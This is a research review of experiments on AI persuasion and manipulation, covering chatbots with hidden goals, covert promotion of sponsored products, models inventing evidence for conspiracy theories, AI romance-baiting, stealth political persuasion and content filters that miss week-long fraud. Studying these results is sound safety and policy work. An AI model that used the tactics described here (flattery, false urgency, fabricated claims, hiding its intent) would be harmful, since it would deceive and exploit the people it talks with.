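The restriction also lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned, each by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they felt the AI understood them fell by about seven points, so the shorter messages may have left less room for adaptation as well as for facts.

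### Asking for money

The last of these experiments resembles Maya's conversation. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for this charity. Compared with a control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and seven pence more after talking to a canvasser.

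The AI used the same general strategy with everyone, explaining what a donation achieves in practice. That fits the idea that a good generic approach accounts for much of the persuasion. However, participants said the AI did more than the canvassers on all seven tactics the researchers asked about. The biggest differences were in helping participants plan how to give and in building their commitment step by step, both of which an agent can do better if it follows what the person has said. But these ratings might just reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

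The experiment didn't include a slowed-down AI, so it can't show whether volume explains the result. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, so the explanation for opinions may not apply to donations.

Most of the effects faded. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave. The effects on opinions lasted slightly better. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero.

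### A chatbot that reads the pulse

In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the four, the model also received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. Participants found out about this only halfway through the session.

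Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the sensors on and 2.33 with them off. Over the whole session, their opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 conversations with the sensors on (53%) and 12 of 46 with them off (26%).

In the conversations with sensing, the model received both sensor data and a prompt instruction to infer the person's state and choose a tone to suit it. A pilot test tried these separately and together, and four researchers judged whether the replies adapted to emotion. They said yes in 99.6% of cases when the model had both the data and the instruction, 15.1% with the instruction alone, and 2.8% with the data alone.

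The judges didn't assess whether the replies would persuade anyone, or whether the model had identified the emotion correctly. A racing heart can mean anger, interest or discomfort with the headset. If the model had received somebody else's heart rate, it might have written equally emotional replies that worked just as well. Shuffling the data between participants could test this.

Sensing also changed the chatbot's style. With sensing on, conversations were slightly shorter, and on average 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off. The chatbot may have seemed more persuasive because it made more statements, regardless of what it inferred about the person. That would fit the poor results of deep canvassing.

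Opinions moved an extra 0.57 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07), but the size of the effect is very uncertain because the study had 24 people and used different topics in each condition. Still, it comes closer than the larger studies to comparing persuasion with and without live inference, and it gives some reason to think live information could be more useful than a profile.

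### What the target does to the conversation

An agent can also adapt by giving in. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, GPT-4o had to take the opposite side from each participant on an everyday controversy, such as whether high schools should require community service. Of the 266 people recruited, some read a statement and could search the web, some talked to GPT-4o, and some talked to a version given their background, general opinions and reasons for their view. Afterwards, the researchers had the model rate its own position in light of the conversation.

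| Condition | Average change in people's ratings (five-point scale) | Average change in the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 0.75 | None |
| Conversation | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Conversation with personal information | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who talked to the model did not change their ratings detectably more than the readers did. These figures count changes in either direction, so they are a poor measure of persuasion. The model's position shifted much more, usually from its assigned side towards neutral. For example, when one participant said that selling location data felt dystopian, the model agreed that this could feel intrusive and softened its position. Participants perceived a smaller shift in the model's position than the researchers measured.

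The researchers conclude that personal information increased the shifts on both sides. The evidence for people is weak, because neither version of the chatbot had a significant effect on them. The model's larger shift suggests a problem for anyone building a persuasive agent, since an agent that knows more about a person may use that knowledge to agree with them. This isn't true of every model. MIT Sloan describes a study of Boston Consulting Group consultants in which a model defended its answer harder the more they challenged it.

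People also behave differently when they think they are talking to a machine. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, people said an AI has no real opinions or that its position is fixed, so they presumably saw little point in trying to change its mind.

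The agent was the same in both groups, so none of this extra persuasion can come from its skill. The effect may even leave the agent with less information about what people believe, since their objections are some of its best evidence.

Tomaino's finding suggests another reason slowing the AI down made it less persuasive against the debaters. Participants weren't told what they were talking to, but an instant 300-word reply is a strong clue that it's an AI. They rated the restricted AI as 7.5 points more human-like, so they may have argued with it more. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of counterarguments.

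### Putting a range on adaptation

In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o's message had an effect of 6.1 points with no adaptation, and its conversations had an effect of about nine. Adaptation could therefore account for at most about a third of the conversations' effect, and the same is true for GPT-4.5. Giving the models a profile of the person added less than half a point beyond what they could learn from the conversation.

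This range isn't strict. Conversation lets people argue back, which could hide some of the benefit of adapting. The range also applies to political opinions, where many people haven't heard the basic facts and can learn a lot from a generic argument. People deciding whether to leave a job or quit smoking have probably heard the generic arguments already, and their reasons for hesitating may differ more from person to person.

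Within these limits, there is a fairly good case that adaptation plays a small part. Prompts that favoured facts persuaded people more than a prompt that favoured listening, and the AI lost its lead over experts when it had to write less, even though it could still read the replies. In MindGames, o3 persuaded about half of its human targets while asking them almost nothing. These results fit the bike shop example, in which strong generic arguments left little to gain from knowing the customer.

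The main reason for doubt is that the persuader could read the replies in all of these conversations. A model that answers an objection about cost with a fact about cost is adapting, even if the researchers count the fact as information. Some of the benefit they attribute to facts may therefore come from matching them to the person's replies. Neither the small effect of profiles nor the tie with the debaters can rule this out.

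A direct test would have to withhold what the replies reveal about the person without making the agent rude. An agent that ignored people's questions would annoy them, and the experiment would measure that annoyance. A second model could filter each reply, passing on direct questions and removing anything about the person's reasons, feelings or circumstances. If Maya said that money was tight and asked whether the charity works in Kenya, the agent would receive only the question about Kenya. Its answer could be just as polite and informative, but nothing in its input would prompt it to ask for a smaller donation.

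## When the agent's goal conflicts with the target's interests

An agent that studies people in order to influence them can look manipulative by design. The argument is that the agent learns something about the target, uses it without the target's knowledge, and picks messages for their effect rather than their truth. On this view, doing all three is manipulation, however helpful the conversation seems.

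Learning about a person doesn't in itself make influence manipulative, since good teachers and doctors do it all the time. If a pupil adds fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms, a teacher who never discovers this will explain the wrong thing. A doctor who doesn't know that a patient stopped taking pills because of nausea may just prescribe more of them.

Teachers also use what they learn without saying so. This teacher might ask the pupil for 1/2 + 1/2 because the pupil's method gives 2/4, which is only a half. The sum would expose the mistake just as well if she explained why she chose it. By contrast, a salesman might say that only two bikes are left because he has noticed that the customer hates missing out. His remark would be much less persuasive if he explained why he made it. Secrecy is also worse when people might have refused permission, as with the chatbot that used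 people's heart rates before telling them.

The premise about truth runs two things together. Write $b$ for the agent's estimate of the target's state and $M$ for the set of messages it is willing to send. An agent that chooses for effect sends

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} \Pr(\text{success} \mid m, b).$$

A good teacher does this too, but her $M$ contains only honest explanations. If $M$ contains everything the agent can write, the agent will tell the truth only when doing so best serves its goal.

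Whether an agent gains by lying also depends on how its success is defined. The teacher succeeds when the pupil can add new fractions, and a false explanation would usually make that less likely. The bike shop's agent succeeds when somebody buys. If an honest safety argument persuades a worried customer to buy 60% of the time and an invented statistic does so 70% of the time, the agent makes more sales by lying.

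A conflict of interest gives an agent a motive to manipulate, but it doesn't make everything the agent says manipulative. A seller, for example, can argue honestly for a higher price. An agent can also manipulate someone whose interests it shares, as a doctor does by exaggerating the risks of smoking to frighten a patient into quitting.

The better test is whether a message gives the target honest reasons that would still count if the target knew how the agent had chosen it. This slightly extends Simon's idea of reasons that people can inspect and reject. The argument therefore doesn't hold for every agent that infers a person's state and acts on it, but it is much stronger against an agent that will say anything to achieve its goal and profits when the target chooses badly.

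### A hidden goal and a list of tricks

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a helpful agent with two agents whose goals conflicted with the user's interests. Each of the 233 participants faced three hypothetical decisions. Some participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, while others considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend or criticism at work.

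Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that showed signs of being a scam, one that went over budget to include unrequested features, and one with a low initial price but an expensive subscription. For coping, they were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an agent and rated them again.

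All three agents ran on GPT-4o. The neutral agent was instructed to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden target among the harmful options. It earned 100 points if the participant chose that target, 50 if they chose another harmful option, and nothing if they chose the good one. The third agent had the same goal and a list of 11 psychological strategies, including flattery, guilt trips and false urgency.

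| Agent | Purchases: harmful shift | Purchases: shift to the good option | Emotional problems: harmful shift | Emotional problems: shift to the good option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with strategies | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

A harmful shift includes a move from one harmful option to another, which partly explains why the neutral agent's figures aren't lower. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures on purchases, but the detailed results give the ones above.)

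The hidden goal clearly changed what people chose, but giving the agent a list of strategies had no visible additional effect. Each group made fewer than 125 decisions, so the study could have missed an effect of ten percentage points in either direction. The list may also have added little because GPT-4o already knew strategies such as flattery from its training data.

The effect of inference is harder to determine because both manipulative agents had instructions to reason about the participant's beliefs, desires and emotions before replying, and all three agents received the participant's personality scores. An agent with the hidden goal but no instructions to reason about the participant would have shown how much that reasoning added.

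Sabour and colleagues report that the agent with the list tailored its strategies. It tried to create pleasant feelings in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and 30% of those about purchases, and it diverted attention from drawbacks more often when discussing purchases. But this is tailoring to the subject of the conversation, which a fixed script written without any knowledge of the person could also do.

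Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful. Among those who discussed purchases, 13% of people who talked to the manipulative agent and 29% of those who talked to the manipulative agent with strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in their comments. The difference could be due to chance. Nobody asked participants directly about ulterior motives, so more may have been suspicious than mentioned it.

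The researchers also looked for traits that made people easier to manipulate, and found that people with lower self-esteem tended to make worse purchases. This finding is tentative because they tested 27 characteristics in each of the two settings, and only two of the 54 results were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

Sabour and colleagues' participants were playing a role and had nothing of their own at stake. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people a bonus and let them spend it. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

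Participants considered a national policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. Gemini 3 Pro then argued for one side over at least five rounds. It was prompted to use manipulative techniques with some participants. With others, it had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. A control group turned over cards that favoured one side.

Afterwards, people could donate some of their bonus to a campaign, invest some in their chosen fund or put some towards a trial of their chosen supplement. The researchers had made up the campaigns, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end. The figures for changing sides cover only people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model.

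| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, told not to deceive | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The researchers had a language model check the policy conversations for eight manipulation techniques, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the prompt called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when it didn't. Yet the share of people who changed sides was only three percentage points higher with the manipulation prompt, a difference that could be due to chance.

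The checker agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of borderline ones. The rates are therefore rough, but a threefold difference is hard to attribute to the checker's mistakes.

Appeals to fear or guilt may have been counterproductive. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's side in conversations where it used them, and more likely to do so where it maligned another group or cast doubt on people's sources of information. The correlations are weak, and Gemini may have used fear and guilt mostly when people were already resisting.

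In the health conversations, by contrast, Gemini did no better than the cards when told not to deceive, but changed significantly more minds when told to manipulate. The researchers checked only the policy conversations for manipulative techniques, so it isn't clear whether Gemini changed more minds through manipulation or simply because it was free to invent things. Participants also found Gemini repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its built-in safeguards made it cautious. The health cards, which claimed to quote reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive and therefore harder to outperform.

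In finance, both versions of Gemini nearly doubled the share of people who changed sides. That comparison makes the model look more persuasive than it is, because the control group had no conversation. Some of the gain may come from people being able to ask how a fund works. Sabour and colleagues' neutral agent is a better baseline in this respect, though the purchases in their study were hypothetical.

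Outcomes also varied by country, with India differing significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to commit money on policy and health, even though fewer of them became more convinced of their initial view. The comparisons pool all participants, including those who only read cards, and the policies and funds differed between countries, so they don't show that Gemini manipulates Indians more easily. The differences may reflect how willing people in each sample are to give up a bonus, regardless of who asks.

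Akbulut and colleagues also ran the policy task with simulated targets. The model's replies were manipulative 64.5% of the time with the manipulative prompt and 22.3% without it, about double the rates with people. The researchers attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. They could also prompt the model more aggressively when no person would read its replies, which may explain part of the increase. Either way, simulated conversations can be a misleading guide to how often a model will try to manipulate people, as well as to whether it will succeed.

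### A bookshop with favourites

Commercial influence usually has a milder aim than a scam. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. A fifth of the books the shop showed them were secretly designated as sponsored. The shop's chatbot ran on one of five leading models.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book (chance: 20%) | Identified sponsored books |
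|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows accuracy, which is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Most people noticed no bias and so scored zero. Only 22% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias, and they usually named the right books.

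The share of people convinced was 20 percentage points lower when the chatbot was told to be subtle about its intent, mainly because it held back the tactics associated with success. A shop would have to choose between selling more sponsored books and hiding its methods.

Of those tactics, adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly were the most strongly associated with a sponsored choice. Linking a sponsored book to the reader's own tastes came third. A chatbot can make a rival book sound worse without knowing anything about the reader, so much of this influence needn't depend on an estimate of the reader's state. However, the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the associations don't prove that any tactic caused the choices.

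The chatbot rarely made things up. It mostly misled people by giving one book an enthusiastic paragraph and the others a lukewarm sentence, and each sentence might pass a fact-check. A rule against false statements would not prevent most of this. It does fail the teacher's test, because few readers would keep trusting a lukewarm description once they knew the chatbot had written it to sell them something else.

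It is less clear that readers were worse off. The shop sponsored books at random from those that matched the reader's request, so a sponsored book was often a reasonable choice. When offered a dollar instead of the book, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else. After learning which books the shop had sponsored, about 5% of them gave up a book they had first decided to keep. The researchers take these results as a sign of real conviction. The results may also mean that many people would have been happy with several of the books. If so, the experiment is better evidence that a chatbot can change what people choose than that it can get them to choose badly.

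People can notice that an agent is steering them and still be influenced. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 steered people towards one of two products without lying. About 36% of participants would have switched products if GPT-4 had favoured the other one. The 61% who noticed the steering were still significantly affected, though less than those who missed it. These cases, and the bookshop with labels, count against defining manipulation as hidden influence.

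### Arguing for what isn't true

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether true claims are more convincing than false ones, which would give an honest agent an advantage over a dishonest one. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it, and the participant rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Fact-checking classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

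One participant half-believed that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o gave them made-up evidence for this, and their belief rose from 49 to 99. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, their belief dropped to 10.

This was an extreme case, but average beliefs also moved both ways. The table leaves out GPT-5.2, which behaved differently from the rest.

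| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

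Truth gave no consistent advantage except when the model had to be accurate. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. People rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. That may be because they had chosen theories they found somewhat plausible, so a model arguing for the theory was partly agreeing with them.

Lying more didn't clearly make the models more persuasive. Claude's share of false claims was about half that of Gemini or Grok, and Claude raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the 2025 experiments on political persuasion suggested the same thing. People seem to respond to a steady supply of specific claims that they can't check during the conversation.

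The instruction to be accurate cut the rise in belief by about 60% and left the arguments against conspiracies about as effective as before. In the formula, it removed false messages from $M$, which weakens only an agent that needs them. Part of the effect came from the roughly 15% of cases in which GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory as instructed, often because it ended up arguing the other side once it started listing facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points.

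When GPT-4o did comply, it still raised belief nearly two-thirds as much as the standard version. It did this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much like the bookshop's chatbot. Telling a model to keep each sentence accurate therefore doesn't guarantee an honest overall picture.

GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote the theory only 21% of the time, even though its prompt allowed it to invent evidence. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but the other three developers hadn't done so. The first experiment also shows that this resistance may help little once somebody removes a model's safeguards.

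Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, participants learned that the model had misled them, and a second conversation went through its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points and ended about 6 points lower than at the start. The correction came immediately, however, and from a source that knew exactly which claims were false. Victims of a real fraud may get no correction until their money is gone, and a romance fraudster has weeks to persuade them to distrust anyone who offers one.

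People also seem more careful about repeating a conspiracy theory than about believing one. The fourth experiment asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it, though nobody actually published anything. After hearing the case against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, that share rose by at most 9 points, even with the models that had raised belief the most.

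Costello and colleagues found that political views and age didn't reliably predict who would be persuaded. People who trusted AI more changed their views more in both directions, while people who used it often were more resistant. Frequent users may have learned what these systems get wrong, or they may differ from others in some way the study didn't measure.

### Teaching people how the model works

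If familiarity does protect people, teaching might too. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a game called LLMimic, in which the player plays a language model in training. Players guess the next word in a text, copy example answers and then choose the replies that a reward system scores highest. The game also shows how a model can pick up biases and use emotional appeals.

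Half of the 274 participants played the game and the other half watched a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked with one of three agents built on ChatGPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no stated reason, and the third ran a hotel booking service with "Featured" hotels.

The game lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. The drop in probability is smaller. For example, if half of the control group had been persuaded, 42% lower odds would mean that 37% of the players were. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4% to 65%. Players also met the agents only minutes after the lesson, so the study doesn't show how long the protection lasts.

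Success rates fell for all three agents, including the one raising money for a genuine charity. Among people who paid, players gave more to the charity than the control group did ($72 against $62) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 against $61). Fan and colleagues suggest that players had become more discerning. But the averages leave out everyone who refused, and the game changed who refused, so the comparison can't show whether players had become more discerning. A lesson that made people turn down honest and dishonest requests alike would protect them much less usefully than an accuracy instruction that weakens only persuasion toward false claims.

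Other defences have done worse. The bookshop's labels made no significant difference to what people chose. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't reliably reduce their influence. The PUPPET conversations showed that automatic detectors can fail to identify the exchanges that changed someone's beliefs. Labels and detectors draw attention to a message's source or style, but people may still have no way to check its claims.

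Developers can also test a model before releasing it. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's safety framework now has an exploratory threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company's nine studies suggest that a good test would need to measure effects on people as well as what the model writes, and that a reassuring result on supplements would be weak evidence that the model is safe on investments.

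### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. One clause covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It applies only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

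The words "or the effect" partly avoid the question of whether a language model can intend anything, though "purposefully" still raises it to some extent. The condition about harm is a bigger obstacle. The bookshop's most covert chatbot probably changed many people's decisions without their knowledge, but only about which e-book to choose. An agent that talked someone into buying a weight-loss medication from a fake supplier would be a much stronger case.

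The Act's preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with other laws. This is narrower than the explicit exclusion of advertising that Werner and colleagues describe. A shop's secret instruction to talk down its other books might not qualify as a legitimate practice.

Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society. The Act counts harm to groups, but a regulator would still have to show that the total was significant and that the system had caused it. Experiments can help establish cause because they compare people who interacted with the agent with people who didn't. They are much less useful for showing significant harm, because ethics committees wouldn't let researchers inflict it. A regulator would have to judge how far results from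 experiments with e-books and three-dollar bonuses apply when someone's savings are at stake.

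## Loops that run for days or weeks, and cases outside the laboratory

People who lose their savings to an online fraudster have often been talking to the fraudster for weeks. Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes, so they are a poor guide to what an agent could do in a month.

Suppose Maya talks to the charity's agent every evening. If the agent stores what she says and she mentions a pay rise in the third week, it can drop its old note that money is tight. It can also check its guesses against what she does, such as whether she makes the donation she promised, and try a different approach the next day if a message doesn't work. Maya may also come to trust the agent as she would a friend, and agree to things she would refuse a stranger.

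She also has more chances to notice that every conversation comes round to wells, or to get bored and stop replying. Even a small daily risk adds up. If 2% of targets leave each day, 87% are still there after a week and 32% after eight weeks. An agent that waited eight weeks instead of one to make its request would have to succeed 2.7 times as often with the people who stayed, just to come out even. (The 2% is purely illustrative.)

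### A week of messages from two strangers

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster befriends or courts somebody online and then steers them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) tested whether a language model could do the befriending. The researchers recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for what they described as a study of online relationships, and told them they would get to know two people by text message. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training. The other was an agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, kept summaries of earlier days and imitated the way people text. Both partners followed a seven-day plan for building trust, and the researchers asked participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each.

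On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of participants, and the human persuaded 18%. Participants also trusted the model more overall and felt a stronger connection with it, though they didn't rate it significantly more reliable.

Only 22 people finished the study, so the percentages amount to about ten people installing the model's app and four installing the human's. Because everyone received both requests, the strength of the result depends on how many people installed both apps. By an exact test, the difference is statistically significant only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's. The human recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some people may also have preferred one app to the other.

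The staff members were not fraudsters, and an experienced criminal might have done better. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, and one described it as a very good listener. Part of the model's advantage may have been that it was always attentive, while the staff members were university employees doing an unusual task at work.

It is hard to tell how much the model's estimate of each person contributed, because the researchers didn't test a version without the summaries, or one that was equally friendly but ignored what it had learned. The summaries let the model refer back to earlier conversations, but it once forgot a participant's name, and it accidentally introduced itself again. People accepted its excuses.

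Some participants suspected that the model wasn't human, but nearly all of them dismissed the suspicion. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been a model, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The choice was also fairly easy because, unlike a real victim, the participants had two partners to compare and knew that one was a machine.

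The researchers also tested three commercial content filters on 250 invented week-long dialogues of this kind. None detected the fraud. The filters flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of the dialogues, but always by mistake, such as by treating a friendly joke as harassment. In contrast, Llama Guard 3, one of the three filters, flagged 98% of invented tax scams, which rely on urgent threats. A filter that checks messages one at a time has little to detect when a friendly conversation turns to money only at the end. The researchers didn't run the filters on the participants' own conversations.

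### Eight weeks of passing remarks

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a much subtler kind of influence on far more people. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and registered voters from three American states used it for everyday tasks for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

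One group's chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. During the final survey, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

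Velez and colleagues counted how many people took the chatbot's side on a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of secret persuasion raised this share by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. The single open conversation raised it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the secret persuasion had a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, which was just statistically significant, and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ.)

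Basic income seldom came up, which explains much of the gap. After five weeks, only a third of the group had heard the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added suggested questions and economic news to everyone's home page, and by the end 60% had heard it mentioned. On average, each person had about 65 conversations, and roughly two of them mentioned basic income.

We can estimate the effect on people who did hear the arguments by dividing the average effect by the extra share of people who heard them:

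$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07.$$

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity can't fully explain the difference. The remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had suggested more openings for the subject heard more arguments, but their opinions didn't change more.

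Timing probably also matters. People gave their opinions straight after the open conversation, whereas many of the passing remarks were weeks old by the time of the survey. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the secret persuasion had an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this as causal, because people who talk about the economy the day before a survey may differ from those who don't. But an earlier test on the same platform also suggests that effects fade. A conversation that presented social media favourably had an effect of 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later. The researchers had planned to check how long the effects on views of basic income lasted, but dropped the second survey because the first effect was so small.

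The chatbot used a fixed estimate of each person's opinion, taken from a survey, to decide which side to argue. It was not instructed to find out why somebody held that opinion or whether an earlier remark had worked. Its eight weeks of contact with each person therefore involved hardly any loop of inferring the person's state and acting on it. The experiment is good evidence that a company would struggle to change opinions quietly by adding a few lines to a chatbot's instructions, but it is weak evidence about an agent that spends eight weeks studying its target.

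### Why one agent did so much better

| | Romance-baiting study | Eight-week study |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get the person to install an app | Change the person's opinion of a policy |
| Contact that served the goal | At least 15 minutes a day for a week | About two brief mentions in eight weeks |
| What the researchers concealed | That the partner was a model | That the chatbot was taking a side |
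| Comparison | A human with a similar plan | The same chatbot without the instruction |
| Measure | One action, right after the request | Survey answers, often weeks after a mention |
| Result | 46% against 18% | A shift of 1 percentage point |

The 1-point figure is a change caused by the chatbot, whereas the 46% is the share of people who said yes, some of whom might have installed a free app for anyone who asked politely. To get a comparable figure, Gressel and colleagues would have needed a partner who made the same request on the first day, before any friendship had formed.

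The goals also differ in difficulty. Someone can install an app as a favour without changing their mind about anything, but the chatbot in the eight-week study had to move people away from an opinion they already held. It also had to stay useful for planning trips and checking facts, while the romance-baiting agent could spend all its time on the relationship.

In the eight-week study, participants in the secret-instruction group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.13 points out of 5, and were a little less inclined to keep using it. Their use didn't fall detectably, but the researchers paid everyone for having at least ten conversations a week, which gave annoyed users a reason to stay that they wouldn't have had outside the study.

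### Attachment, with or without memory

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied how people's feelings about a chatbot change over a month. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers made the model warmer or colder by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activations, multiplied by a strength from −1 to 1. The model joked, expressed emotions and tried to build a relationship at the positive end, and was formal and distant at the negative end.

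People found the warm versions more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Over the same month, participants became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the warm versions. About 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Moderate warmth produced the strongest attachment, and the warmest version put some people off. The chatbot did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health.

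The researchers also gave the model access to earlier conversations with some participants but not others. Participants noticed, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without. Memory made little difference to most outcomes, including how much people liked the chatbot, though it did make them see it as slightly more like a friend. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, the warm versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the cold ones, so a friendly manner can apparently give people the impression that a chatbot knows them.

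*Tailored to you* describes a similar result from Google DeepMind. Over five days, 992 people asked a chatbot for advice about relationships. The chatbot had a memory of earlier days for some people, a profile from a long questionnaire for others, and neither for the rest. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on what it knew about them. But personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information.

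Both trials weaken the idea that an agent needs an increasingly accurate estimate of a person to win their trust. However, neither gave the chatbot a goal that depended on changing what the person believed or did. Remembering someone's job and family may add little to a pleasant chat but still help an agent whose goal is to get their money.

Anna Gausen of AISI argues in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025) that influence can grow with repeated exposure, and she criticises tests that look only at what a model writes. The month-long trial supports her on attachment. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week, though mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Weekly surveys in the eight-week study found no growing effect on opinions.

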